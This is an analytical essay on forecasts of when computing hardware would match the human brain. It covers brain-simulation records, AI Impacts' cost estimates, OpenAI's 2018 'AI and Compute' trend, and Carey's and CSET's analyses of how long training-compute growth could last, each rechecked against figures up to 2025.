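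Modha's group reached human scale in 2012, seven years early. It simulated 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses on Sequoia, a supercomputer with about 1.6 million processor cores at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time, so one second of activity took about 26 minutes. Sequoia's Linpack speed was 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so if speed had scaled perfectly, real time would have needed about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, some 25 times the group's own estimate. The network modeled a chip that IBM was designing, and its wiring was loosely based on the macaque brain. The group said it had not built a realistic human brain, and the simulation did not show whether such a network would think.

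Chris Eliasmith, a theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo, cared more about behaviour. His 2012 model Spaun used 2.5 million simulated neurons to recognize digits, remember lists and write answers with a simulated arm. In 2015 he published a timeline of how many neurons computers could simulate in real time and the behaviours he expected at each stage. He assumed the number of neurons would double every 18 months, or grow tenfold every five years. At that rate a system with a million neurons in 2015 would reach the brain's 10^11 by about 2040. He expected ordinary computers to hit a power limit and neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons, to take over.

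Neuron counts have grown faster than Eliasmith's rate, which gives a hundredfold increase in ten years. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 held 1 million neurons and 256 million synapses. Intel's Hala Point system of 2024 has 1.15 billion neurons, about a thousand times as many. But Hala Point combines 1,152 chips of about a million neurons each, so the growth came from using more chips. It also has only about 110 synapses per neuron, while a human neuron has a thousand or more. Eliasmith's count assumed neurons working in real time in an interactive, real-world environment, and nobody has run a brain model of Hala Point's size that way.

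### The largest simulations, 2024 to 2026

Several groups have simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, or a large part of that number. In 2024 Wenlian Lu and colleagues in Shanghai published a model with 86 billion neurons running on 14,012 GPUs. It has 47.8 trillion synapses, while most estimates for the brain are 100 trillion or more. Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" point that adds up its inputs, slowly loses the total, and fires when the total crosses a threshold.

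In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, the fastest ranked supercomputer. Their program sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the theoretical peak of those nodes. Neurons' signals are small messages sent to scattered places at irregular times, and most of the processors' capacity goes unused while they wait for memory and for each other. Zanichelli and colleagues also name memory and the links between chips as the main hardware limits at this scale. A forecast based on peak FLOP/s therefore gives too early a date, even if its estimate of the brain's compute is correct.

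| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Slower than real time by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modha's group, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,542 times |
| Lu and colleagues, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 times |
| Golosio and colleagues, 2025 (macaque visual areas) | 4.1 million | 24 billion | about 15 times |
| Feng and colleagues, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | not published |

Feng and colleagues give the computing time for their main runs, about 2,900 seconds, but not how much brain activity those runs covered.

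The macaque model comes from Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*. They also calculated that their method could fit 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex, on the German supercomputer JUPITER. The largest networks they ran used 1,024 GPUs. They estimated the bigger cases by having four processes each build its share of a larger network, without simulating any activity in it. Futurism's *Computer Brain* mistakenly presented the calculation as a demonstration that a cortex-sized network could run on JUPITER.

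Simulations that model neurons in more detail still cover much smaller brains. In November 2025 the Allen Institute (2025) announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, with nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The neurons' electrical properties are modelled on real cells, and the run used more than 145,000 of the machine's nodes. Feng's network has nearly 4,000 times as many synapses, but they are fixed, so the network cannot learn.

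Feng and colleagues also saved memory by not storing most of the synapses. The program draws each neuron's connections from a random number generator, discards them, and regenerates the same ones the next time the neuron fires. In tests this cut memory use to 22% of the original. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich had used the same idea in 2005 to simulate 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors, which took 50 days per simulated second. Sandberg and Bostrom knew of that run and judged it "rather ill suited for brain emulation". Random connections can reproduce the brain's statistics, but an emulation needs the connections of an actual brain.

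### Why the hardware did not produce a working brain

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the clearest evidence that computing power was not the main obstacle. It has about 300 neurons, biologists published its wiring in 1986, and a single modern GPU can easily simulate its whole nervous system. Models of the worm in a simulated body reproduce some of its behaviours. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, a highly predictive model trained on recordings alone would need almost ten times as much neural data as exists.

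No one has mapped the wiring of a human brain. The largest piece that anyone has imaged finely enough to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and the images take up 1.4 petabytes. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, and people then spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron they checked. At that pace, 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million working years. Automated methods are improving quickly, and mapping a neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100, compared with $16,500 for the worm. At $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Imaging a whole human brain within a decade would take around 30,000 electron microscopes.

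Lu's and Feng's groups had no map of the individual connections in a human brain, so both used brain scans to estimate how strongly small regions connect, then assigned each connection at random. The resulting models resemble a human brain in their proportions but don't reproduce any particular person's brain.

A wiring map would also leave out most of the numbers that a simulation needs. Electron microscopy shows where a synapse is but very little about its receptors or about the ion channels that determine when a neuron fires. Researchers can estimate some of these numbers from structure. In mouse cortex, for example, the size of a synapse predicts its strength. Researchers would have to record from neurons to fit the rest, and in people they can do this only during surgery or through medical implants. One high-density probe records about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

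The strongest evidence for the optimists comes from the fruit fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from the wiring map of an adult fly's brain, with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They fitted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. Of 164 experimental predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, the model got 91% right. So a good map can make up for a lot of missing detail. But Shiu's group could check those predictions by switching particular neurons on and off in living flies, which nobody can do at that scale in people.

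The tests available for human-scale models are much weaker. Lu and colleagues compared theirs with functional MRI scans, which track blood flow averaged over hundreds of thousands of neurons. The correlation was 0.98 in the regions that received input and 0.75 across the cortex. But they had tuned the model to the same kind of scan, and many different networks could produce the same averages. Feng and colleagues showed the firing of 5,638 of the 86 billion neurons in their model under normal and epileptic conditions, and acknowledged an apparent mismatch between such simulations and MRI signals. Neither group claims that its model can see, remember or make decisions.

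Researchers have stricter tests for small animals. In one benchmark, a model must predict 30 seconds of activity in about 70,000 neurons of a zebrafish larva from the previous 10 seconds. Some researchers have proposed judging a simulated animal by whether its behaviour can be told apart from the real animal's. The field has no agreed standard, and Sandberg and Bostrom complained in 2008 that neuroscientists used ad hoc tests for their models.

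They foresaw much of this. They called their dates the earliest possible ones, and wrote that scanning would need heavy automation and that inferring how neurons and synapses work from their structure would need a research push. They named computing power and funding for scanning facilities as the factors most likely to hold back large simulations. They were right about funding but wrong about computing power, which arrived years before the data did. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a living human brain may never be possible, however cheap computers become.

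## AI Impacts' estimates of when hardware matches the brain

Sandberg and Bostrom looked for the year when $1 million would buy enough computing power to simulate a brain. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, asked when computing power equivalent to a brain's would cost no more than a person's wages. The group combined hardware prices it had collected with other people's estimates of the brain's computing power, and later added its own. It published every input and its doubts about them, so anyone can now replace the numbers that turned out wrong.

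### The hourly cost of a brain

In April 2015, the cheapest computing AI Impacts could find cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s. Spread over three years of continuous use, or about 26,000 hours, that was about $10^-13 an hour for one FLOP/s. Grace multiplied this price by five estimates of the brain's computing power. Matching the brain cost $3 an hour on Moravec's estimate, $1,000 on Kurzweil's, and $1 trillion on the most detailed of Sandberg and Bostrom's simulation estimates.

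Grace then compared these costs with a worker paid $100 an hour, assuming computing prices would keep falling tenfold every four years. On Moravec's estimate, hardware became cheaper than the worker in about 2009, and on Kurzweil's it would do so in about 2019. The three simulation estimates gave 2027, 2043 and 2055.

The last two columns of the table show her calculation redone using 32-bit numbers and Epoch AI's figures for the average price of AI chips at the end of 2025 and their rate of improvement since 2023.

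| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour, 2015 | Falls to $100, Grace's forecast | Cost per hour, end of 2025 | Falls to $100, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | 2009 | $0.03 | before 2015 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 | $9 | late 2019 |
| Simplified neurons | 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 | $870 | 2031 |
| Electrical behaviour | 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 | $8.7 million | 2054 |
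| Chemistry | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 | $8.7 billion | 2071 |

Grace's trend implied hourly costs for the end of 2025 that were about four times too low. That is a good result for a ten-year forecast, but it came from two larger errors that nearly cancelled. AI Impacts concluded in its 2017 revision of *Current FLOPS prices* (2015) that its 2015 price had been 10 to 100 times too high, which it blamed on "error and noise". Prices then fell much more slowly than the tenfold every four years that the trend assumed.

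The group never fully explained the first error. According to AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* (2018), the $3 figure came from benchmark tests of graphics cards paired with processors, and included the price of both. Later price lists used the theoretical peak performance of the card alone, which makes computing look cheaper, but the group did not expect this to explain so large a gap. If the price was thirty times too high, hardware matching Kurzweil's estimate of the brain already cost about $33 an hour when Grace was writing, and the date she expected to be four years away had already passed.

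### Passing the brain's computing power uneventfully

Grace thought the dates were useful even though they spanned half a century, because forecasters could learn from watching them pass. If human-level AI lacked only hardware, someone should build it soon after a brain's worth of computing became affordable. If no one did, forecasters could rule out the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important and start to doubt the milder view that it is pretty important. Forecasters should therefore expect human-level AI sooner if they learn that brain-equivalent hardware is close, but later if they learn that it arrived long ago.

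As a made-up example, suppose a forecaster thinks hardware and software are equally likely to be the decisive factor. If hardware is decisive, the chance of human-level AI within ten years of hardware matching the brain's computing power is 80%. If software is decisive, the chance is 10%. If human-level AI hasn't arrived ten years after the match, the probability that hardware is decisive falls from 50% to 18%.

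But this assumes the forecaster knows when the ten years began. If there is only a 30% chance that hardware has matched the brain, and both views rule out human-level AI before it does, the same ten years lower the probability only to 44%. Uncertainty about the brain's computing power makes the argument much weaker, which is why Grace wanted better estimates of it.

### How fast prices were falling

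Grace's figure of four years for a tenfold fall in price came from AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), which compared four histories of computer prices. The histories agreed well about recent decades, but two drew on Moravec's data, and only two had data after 2002. One of those two apparently covered only ordinary processors and showed a sharp decline in its last few years. The other was a Wikipedia table that AI Impacts called dubious.

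Two and a half years later the group checked the trend against recent prices. Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, reported that a tenfold fall in price now seemed to take about twelve years. She called the data a mess in which fixing one error mostly revealed several more. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) gave a range of 10 to 16 years for the same fall. The group saw no particular slowdown between 2011 and 2017, so prices had probably already been falling at the slower rate for years when Grace made her 2015 forecast.

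| Estimate | Hardware and period | Years for a tenfold fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2015 | All types, about 1990–2015 | 4 |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Cheapest graphics chips, 2011–2017 | 10–16 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Graphics chips at 32 bits, 2011–2020 | 17 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Graphics chips at 16 bits, 2015–2020 | 10 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | 16-bit multiply-and-add only, 2015–2020 | 5 |
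| Epoch AI, 2022 | All graphics chips, 2006–2021 | 8.2 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Graphics chips used in AI, 2006–2021 | 6.9 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 5.7 |

Epoch AI's rates fall between the two that AI Impacts published in 2015 and 2017. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from which chips each group counted. AI Impacts tracked the cheapest computing on sale at any given time. When Epoch AI did the same, it got 9.8 years, close to the fast end of AI Impacts' 2017 range. AI Impacts' later figures were also affected by a rise in the prices of used and older cards in 2017, when cryptocurrency miners were buying them.

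The three rows for 2020 come from AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), and show how much the estimate depends on the kind of arithmetic. At 32 bits, the price per FLOP/s had almost stopped falling. AI Impacts found no card with a lower launch price per FLOP/s than the cheapest of 2017, which cost $0.03 per billion FLOP/s. It offered $20 on Facebook to anyone who could find one, and nobody claimed the money. The average AI chip sold at the end of 2025 still cost about $0.02 per billion FLOP/s at 32 bits, although this figure includes NVIDIA's high margins on data-centre chips.

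Chipmakers improved the shorter formats much faster. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has described a 25-fold gain every five years, or tenfold every 3.6 years, which is faster than Grace's original trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that such claims rest on a few recent chip designs and mix 16-bit arithmetic with formats as short as 4 bits, which suit fewer tasks. Grace's four-year trend holds only if switching to shorter formats counts as progress.

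### Measuring the brain by its communication

FLOP/s measures arithmetic, but large computers also spend much of their time moving information between their parts. AI Impacts estimated that the brain uses at least a tenth of its energy for communication. In May 2015 the group therefore estimated the brain's speed in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a supercomputer benchmark. A computer running the benchmark builds a network of linked points and searches outward from one of them. Its score is the number of links it follows each second.

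In the brain, neurons are the points and synapses are the links, and a signal follows a link each time it crosses a synapse. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) sets out the calculation:

- synapses: 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14
- signals per synapse per second: 0.1 to 2
- brain's speed: 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS, or 18 to 640 trillion

Sequoia, the supercomputer on which Modha's group had simulated 530 billion neurons, held the record at 23 trillion TEPS. On this measure, the best computer of 2015 was already between one-thirtieth as fast as a brain and equally fast.

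AI Impacts valued the estimate because it was relatively independent of Moravec's and Kurzweil's. It is less independent of Bostrom's and Carlsmith's synapse counts, which start from the same multiplication. The main difference is that those counts then require a guess at the computation done for each signal, which TEPS avoids by ignoring what happens inside a neuron. The benchmark's networks also have only 32 links per point, while AI Impacts estimated 3,600 to 6,400 per neuron.

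Matching the brain in TEPS cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour in 2015. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, expected the price to fall to $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029. She wrote that if that hardware were enough for human-level AI, AI should be replacing well-paid people once the price fell that far.

The record has since risen eighteenfold. NVIDIA reported 410 trillion TEPS on 8,192 of its H100 chips, which is well inside the range for the brain. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 per chip, those chips cost about $213 million, or $520 per billion TEPS. The price fell about 21-fold from $11,000 in 2015, in a little over ten years. On Grace's trend, it would have fallen about four hundredfold.

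If the chips last five years, as AI Impacts assumed, hardware that matches the brain's TEPS (traversed edges per second) now costs between $210 and $7,600 an hour. The low estimate is still above the $100 an hour that AI Impacts projected for 2022. The high estimate would have to fall 76-fold in three or four years to reach $100 by 2029, the projected date.

### The 2017 timeline

In December 2017 the group combined its estimates into a forecast. It defined human-level hardware as hardware that performs as many computations per second as a brain and costs no more to run than a person. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) gives the formula:

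T = log_R(H ÷ C)

T is the number of years to wait, H is the FLOP/s per dollar needed, C is the FLOP/s per dollar available in 2017, and R is the factor by which FLOP/s per dollar grows each year.

To find H, AI Impacts first converted the brain's TEPS into FLOP/s. Its *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports that eight supercomputers each achieved one to two billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s. Applying this ratio to the brain gives 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s, though the group had not checked whether the ratio holds there.

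It then assumed that a buyer would pay at most $100 an hour, day and night for three years. This comes to $2.6 million, so the hardware must deliver 0.4 to 13 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. The budget is generous, since a person works less than a quarter of those hours, but a machine could work all of them.

The group put C at 0.3 to 30 × 10^9, a hundredfold range that reflects its trouble with prices. R ranged from 1.16 (a tenfold gain in 16 years) to 1.78 (a tenfold gain in four years). The most extreme combinations gave dates from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. The group then repeated the calculation with probability distributions, once using its own brain estimate and once using a much wider set of estimates, and weighted the results 60% and 40%. It concluded that human-level hardware had a 30% chance of already existing, a 45% chance of arriving by 2040, and a 25% chance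 of arriving later.

At the end of 2025, $2.6 million bought AI chips capable of about 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 32-bit precision or 4.6 × 10^17 at 8-bit precision. The 32-bit figure is inside the group's range for the brain, and the 8-bit figure is above it.

| Precision | FLOP/s per dollar, end of 2025 | Compared with 0.4–13 × 10^10 | When it passes the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.4 × 10^10 | Inside, about 70% of the way up | late 2028 |
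| 16 bits | 8.8 × 10^10 | Inside, near the top | end of 2026 |
| 8 bits | 1.75 × 10^11 | Above | early 2025 |

The "70% of the way up" figure is measured in orders of magnitude. If we keep the group's 60% and 40% weights and spread the probability evenly by orders of magnitude within each set of brain estimates, there is roughly a 54% chance that human-level hardware now exists at 32-bit precision and a 74% chance at 8-bit. The 2017 forecast implied about a 48% chance by now, if the middle 45% of its probability is spread evenly over the years to 2040. Hardware has progressed about as fast as that forecast implied, or slightly faster.

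One reason to discount this result is that the ratio used to convert TEPS into FLOP/s came from supercomputers, whose speed engineers normally measure at 64 bits. At that precision, a dollar buys less than 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s of AI chips, which is below the range. Hardware also falls short in TEPS: $2.6 million of H100 chips would reach only about 5 trillion, and the lowest estimate for the brain is 18 trillion. Newer chips offer more than twice the computing per dollar, which might nearly close the gap at the low end. Hardware has therefore matched the brain in the arithmetic that AI uses, but probably not yet in the communication from which the group derived its estimate.

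### What Grace's test shows now

Hardware that matches Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed has cost less than $100 an hour since 2009 at the latest, and now costs about three cents an hour. Nobody built human-level AI in the decade after 2009, so Moravec's estimate and the view that affordable hardware is all that matters cannot both be right. AI Impacts concluded more cautiously in 2017 that the uneventful years so far were "some evidence against hardware progress being so important".

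The years since late 2019, the recalculated date for Kurzweil's estimate, have been eventful. Epoch AI's index of the best models' abilities has risen 14 points a year since the first models trained to reason at length appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. But Legg, for one, does not count AGI as achieved. Grace did not specify what would count as an event, and her test gives no result for a period in which AI improved enormously without clearly reaching human level.

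AI took off during the period when Grace expected a heightened chance of it. This is some support for the view that hardware matters, but the period was very long. Her five dates run from 2009 to 2055, so a breakthrough at almost any time in the first half of the century would have matched one of them. Even the narrower 2017 range spans nine to thirteen years at the rates Epoch AI has measured.

Price trends also suggest that software plays a large role. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen around five- to tenfold a year. Chips improve by about 50% a year, which accounts for only a sixth to a quarter of that fall, measured in doublings. The rest comes from sources such as better models and more efficient ways to run them.

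But researchers may have found the better software because they had more hardware. In 2017, the blogger at Bayesian Investor responded to the claim that AlphaGo Zero showed the importance of algorithms, arguing that someone with the knowledge of 2015 and the hardware of 2020 could have found its algorithm by trial and error. Muehlhauser wrote in 2016 that people often credited deep learning to new algorithms running on graphics chips designed for other purposes, and he saw no clear way to divide the credit between the algorithms and the chips.

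Muehlhauser gave hardware extrapolations very little weight. He thought the brain's computing power was too uncertain, and said that every adjustment he had seen for the difficulty of software seemed to be based on the forecaster's intuition. He noted that computers had probably had the power of a honeybee's brain for some time, but nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own energy and built a home in the wild. He also warned against being reassured that these extrapolations agreed with surveys of experts, since the experts may have taken their dates from Moravec and Kurzweil. His own 70% range for AI that could do 95% of human occupations was 10 to 120 years, which was too wide to be much use in planning for the 2020s.

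His definition shows how much Grace's dates depended on the $100 wage. He allowed the machine to cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker, or $1 million an hour on her figures. Hardware matching Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simplified neurons cost $100,000 an hour in 2015, so it was already cheap enough by that standard. The first human-level system could be worth such a price for research, if not for ordinary work, so a wage is a better guide to when AI would become common than to when it would first exist.

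The larger problem is that the wage covers only running a program, not training it. A $2.6 million set of chips running at its 32-bit peak would need about 140 years to do the computation in Grok 4's training run. If the software had to come from training on that scale, Grace's comparison gave no reason to expect success on a budget based on a worker's wage as soon as hardware matched the brain. Computing power could have been the main obstacle even though Moravec's date passed in 2009 without a breakthrough, because the developers who later made rapid progress had budgets hundreds of times larger than the one in Grace's calculation.

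## OpenAI's "AI and Compute" and its two readings, 2018

In May 2018 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco, published *AI and compute*, a blog post estimating how much computation went into training fifteen well-known AI systems, which Grace's comparison had left out. AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) took more than 300,000 times as much computation to train as AlexNet, the image classifier whose success in 2012 set off the deep learning boom. That is a doubling every 3.4 months. A doubling every two years, the usual pace of Moore's law, would have given a sevenfold increase.

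OpenAI's chief technology officer used the finding to argue that human-level AI might come sooner than most people expected. Others thought the growth was too expensive to last, and one of them took it as a sign that AI progress would soon disappoint.

### Counting the operations

OpenAI measured training runs in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second for a whole day, which comes to about 10^20 operations. When a paper described its system fully enough, OpenAI's staff counted the operations for each training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and a guess at how much of that speed the program used, typically a third. AlexNet's makers had trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards:

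2 cards × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

Counting the operations directly gave 0.0054. The staff aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three. That was enough here because, with compute doubling every 3.4 months, a threefold error shifts a system by about five months on the trend.

Better chips explained part of the growth, but OpenAI thought most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. It expected that this could go on for several more years. The hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars to buy, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, "so absolute limits remain far away". But training compute was growing tenfold every year, and at that rate the cost of the hardware would rise from a few million dollars to $1 trillion in five to six years if the price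 of compute didn't fall.

### Brockman's five years

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, presented the finding to two House subcommittees on 26 June 2018. He said OpenAI expected the growth "to continue for the next five years" on proven hardware, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He said the growth since 2012 was as if a phone battery that lasted a day had come to last 800 years, and that five more years would extend that to 100 million years. His arithmetic was right, since doubling every 3.5 months for five years gives a 145,000-fold increase.

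Brockman's forecast was too high by a factor of around a thousand. The largest known training run in June 2023 was GPT-4's, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. AlphaGo Zero had used 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the record had grown between 60- and 250-fold. His written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, made a weaker claim, that existing methods of computing allowed "substantial increases in compute each year for at least the next five years". That was true, although developers made little use of this for the first two years or so.

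Brockman defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. He told the subcommittees that OpenAI did not know whether the coming growth in computing would be enough to produce it, but could not confidently rule that out. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, told the same hearing that general AI was unlikely to be fully achieved for decades, if at all. Nobody had built AGI by 2023, but Brockman had given no probability, so his statement cannot be scored. Brockman also said new systems were starting to rely less on examples that people had labelled, and mentioned an OpenAI network, the first of the GPT models, that had learned from 7,000 books.

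### Carey's cost limit

In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), Ryan Carey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked how long anyone could afford the trend. He wrote it in July as a guest post for AI Impacts. The calculation depends on how fast the cost of the largest run grows, what that run cost in 2018, and the most that anyone would pay.

Training compute that doubles every 3.5 months grows tenfold in 0.97 years. Carey assumed that the price of computing falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years, based on AI Impacts' long-run and recent trends. From these rates, he calculated that the cost of the largest training run rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

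He started from AlphaGo Zero, which he thought had cost about $10 million, including trial runs. DeepMind had reportedly trained it on hardware worth up to $35 million, which other projects also used. The final run alone would have cost $35 million at Google's public rental prices, but he guessed that Google's own costs were a tenth of that, or about $3 million.

He set the ceiling at $200 billion, about 1% of American GDP. The Manhattan Project had taken roughly that share at its peak, and NASA about half as much during the Apollo programme. Going from $10 million to $200 billion is a 20,000-fold increase, or 4.3 factors of ten, which takes five to six years at his rates.

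There is a slip in the footnotes. To find how fast costs rise, one subtracts the yearly fall in prices from the yearly growth in compute, both in factors of ten:

years for a tenfold rise in cost = 1 ÷ (1/0.97 − 1/P)

P is the number of years prices take to fall tenfold. Carey used 0.97 where the formula needs 1/0.97. With this corrected, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years, and the $200 billion run arrives in four and a half to five and a half years. The mistake is too small to affect his conclusion.

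Companies would reach their limit earlier. Amazon and Google each had research budgets of around $20 billion, so Carey took that as the most a private developer could spend on one run, which the trend would reach in 3.5 to 4.5 years. If new kinds of chip made computing a thousand times cheaper than expected, a government could continue the trend for another three or four years. The trend therefore had to end within 3.5 to 10 years, between early 2022 and mid-2028. For it to last longer, the economy would have to start growing tenfold a year. Carey called Brockman's forecast "bold", because after five years no company could keep up, and even the American government would have at most another year.

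Carey was right that the trend could not last, and nobody has come near his $200 billion ceiling for a training run. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's run cost about $490 million, or about 1/400 of that. The estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI, but only a very large error would change the conclusion. All the AI chips sold in the world in 2025 cost $196 billion, so a run at Carey's ceiling would have needed about a year's supply.

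His assumption about prices also held up. If AlphaGo Zero's final run cost $3 million, a dollar bought 19 times as many operations in Grok 4's run eight years later. At that rate, the price of compute falls tenfold every six years, which is well inside his range.

The same method still gives a usable limit. If training costs keep rising from the cost of Grok 4 at Epoch AI's rate of 3.5 times a year, the largest run will cost $20 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in 2030. But the $20 billion ceiling now looks too low, because Anthropic alone is spending close to $40 billion a year on computing of all kinds, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

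### The trend had already broken

The trend ended even though several companies could have paid to continue it. From 2018 to early 2021, the largest known training run grew by less than one doubling, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took only about twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero and probably cost between $5 million and $12 million. To stay on OpenAI's line, someone would have had to train a model with about a hundred times as much by early 2021, at a cost of somewhere between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

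Carey had said that his dates were upper limits and that the trend might stop sooner if AI research proved less useful than expected, so its early end does not contradict him. It does show that a spending limit is a poor guide to when growth will slow. Developers had no reason to spend billions in 2019, because nobody had yet shown that a model costing that much would be worth it.

The trend was also less solid than it looked, because OpenAI had fitted its line to a few systems and the steepness depended heavily on DeepMind's Go programs at the end of it. Those programs were unusual because self-play could use as much computation as DeepMind chose to give it, and Google made the chips. The six-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022 is based on about ten times as much data, and Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* concludes that compute doubled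 about half as fast as many analyses based on OpenAI's figure had assumed. Carey's was one of those analyses. If training compute doubles every six months, it grows fourfold a year, and cost would have taken between eight and twelve years to reach $200 billion.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, repeated the exercise around the start of 2022. It extended OpenAI's line and found that training one model would cost more than American GDP by June 2026. If the price of computing halved every two years, that date would move back by only eleven months. Chips would run out earlier, since by the end of 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. A tenfold error in the estimated number of chips would shift this date by only a year.

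CSET saw that GPT-3 was already below the trend line and concluded that growth was probably slowing. It expected future progress to depend much more on efficiency than on "massive increases in compute usage", partly because it is hard to split one model across many chips, and gave the example of a model trained on 4,480 GPUs. This was too pessimistic, because growth had resumed, though at about fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

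### A childhood of computation

Carey also asked what the trend would reach before it ended. A person learns to do most of what adults do in about eighteen years. If an AI system had a learning method as efficient as a person's, similar built-in knowledge and similar data, then enough computation to simulate a brain for eighteen years should let it solve about as wide a range of problems as an eighteen-year-old. This argument converts an estimate of the brain's speed into an amount of training compute, a step that Moravec, Kurzweil and Grace had left out.

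Carey used 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain, the median of the estimates that AI Impacts had collected:

10^18 FLOP/s × 18 years ≈ 6.6 million petaflop/s-days ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP

That was 3,500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero had used, or just under twelve doublings. If the trend held, someone would train such a model within 3.5 years, by early 2022.

Carey matched 10^18 FLOP/s to a simulation with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, which model a cell's electrical behaviour. At 1.2 million FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons, that simulation would need 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about an eighth of his figure. Sandberg and Bostrom had estimated 10^22 FLOP/s for simulating electrical behaviour with thousands of compartments per neuron. The median is therefore best treated as a middle value in a very wide range, not as the compute needed for any particular simulation.

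He added a milestone for learners as slow as AlphaGo Zero, which needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman. At an hour a game, that would take a person 285 years. If the trend held, enough computation to run a brain for that long would be available 14 months after the childhood milestone. He also considered rerunning the evolution of nervous systems, but that would be unaffordable on any budget for decades.

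The table compares these dates with what happened. The row for Kurzweil's estimate applies Carey's method to a figure he did not work out himself.

| Brain estimate | Time simulated | Training compute (FLOP) | Date on the 2018 trend | First known run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s (Moravec) | 18 years | 1.7 × 10^22 | already passed | AlphaGo Zero, 2017, or earlier |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 18 years | 5.7 × 10^24 | early 2020 | GPT-4, 2023 |
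| 10^18 (median) | 18 years | 5.7 × 10^26 | early 2022 | Grok 4, 2025, very nearly |
| 10^18 (median) | 285 years | 9 × 10^27 | early 2023 | about 2027, at fivefold a year |
| 10^25 (chemistry) | 18 years | 5.7 × 10^33 | after the money runs out | none in sight |

Before 2025 no known model had come close to the median childhood. xAI's Grok 3, released in February of that year, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 followed in July with about 5 × 10^26, more than three years later than the trend implied. This is a small error for a forecast that depended on a trend that had already stopped, and it is small because the trend was so steep. Growth by a factor of 3,500 would have taken 3.5 years at OpenAI's rate and actually took a little under eight.

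Under Carey's price assumptions, a training run the size of Grok 4's would have cost between $5 billion and $18 billion in early 2022. Grok 4 cost less than $500 million to train, because xAI trained it three years later on better chips and because Carey's starting price included AlphaGo Zero's trial runs.

Grok 4 could answer graduate-level questions that few eighteen-year-olds could, but it could not learn a new job over a few months, as most of them can. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, by the news site Transformer, it was trained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. This does not refute Carey, who had assumed that the AI would learn as efficiently as a person and from similar data. A language model reads far more than anyone could in a lifetime and has none of a child's experience of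 moving around in the world. Passing the milestone shows that training with as much computation as a childhood involves, at 10^18 FLOP/s, does not produce an adult mind with current methods.

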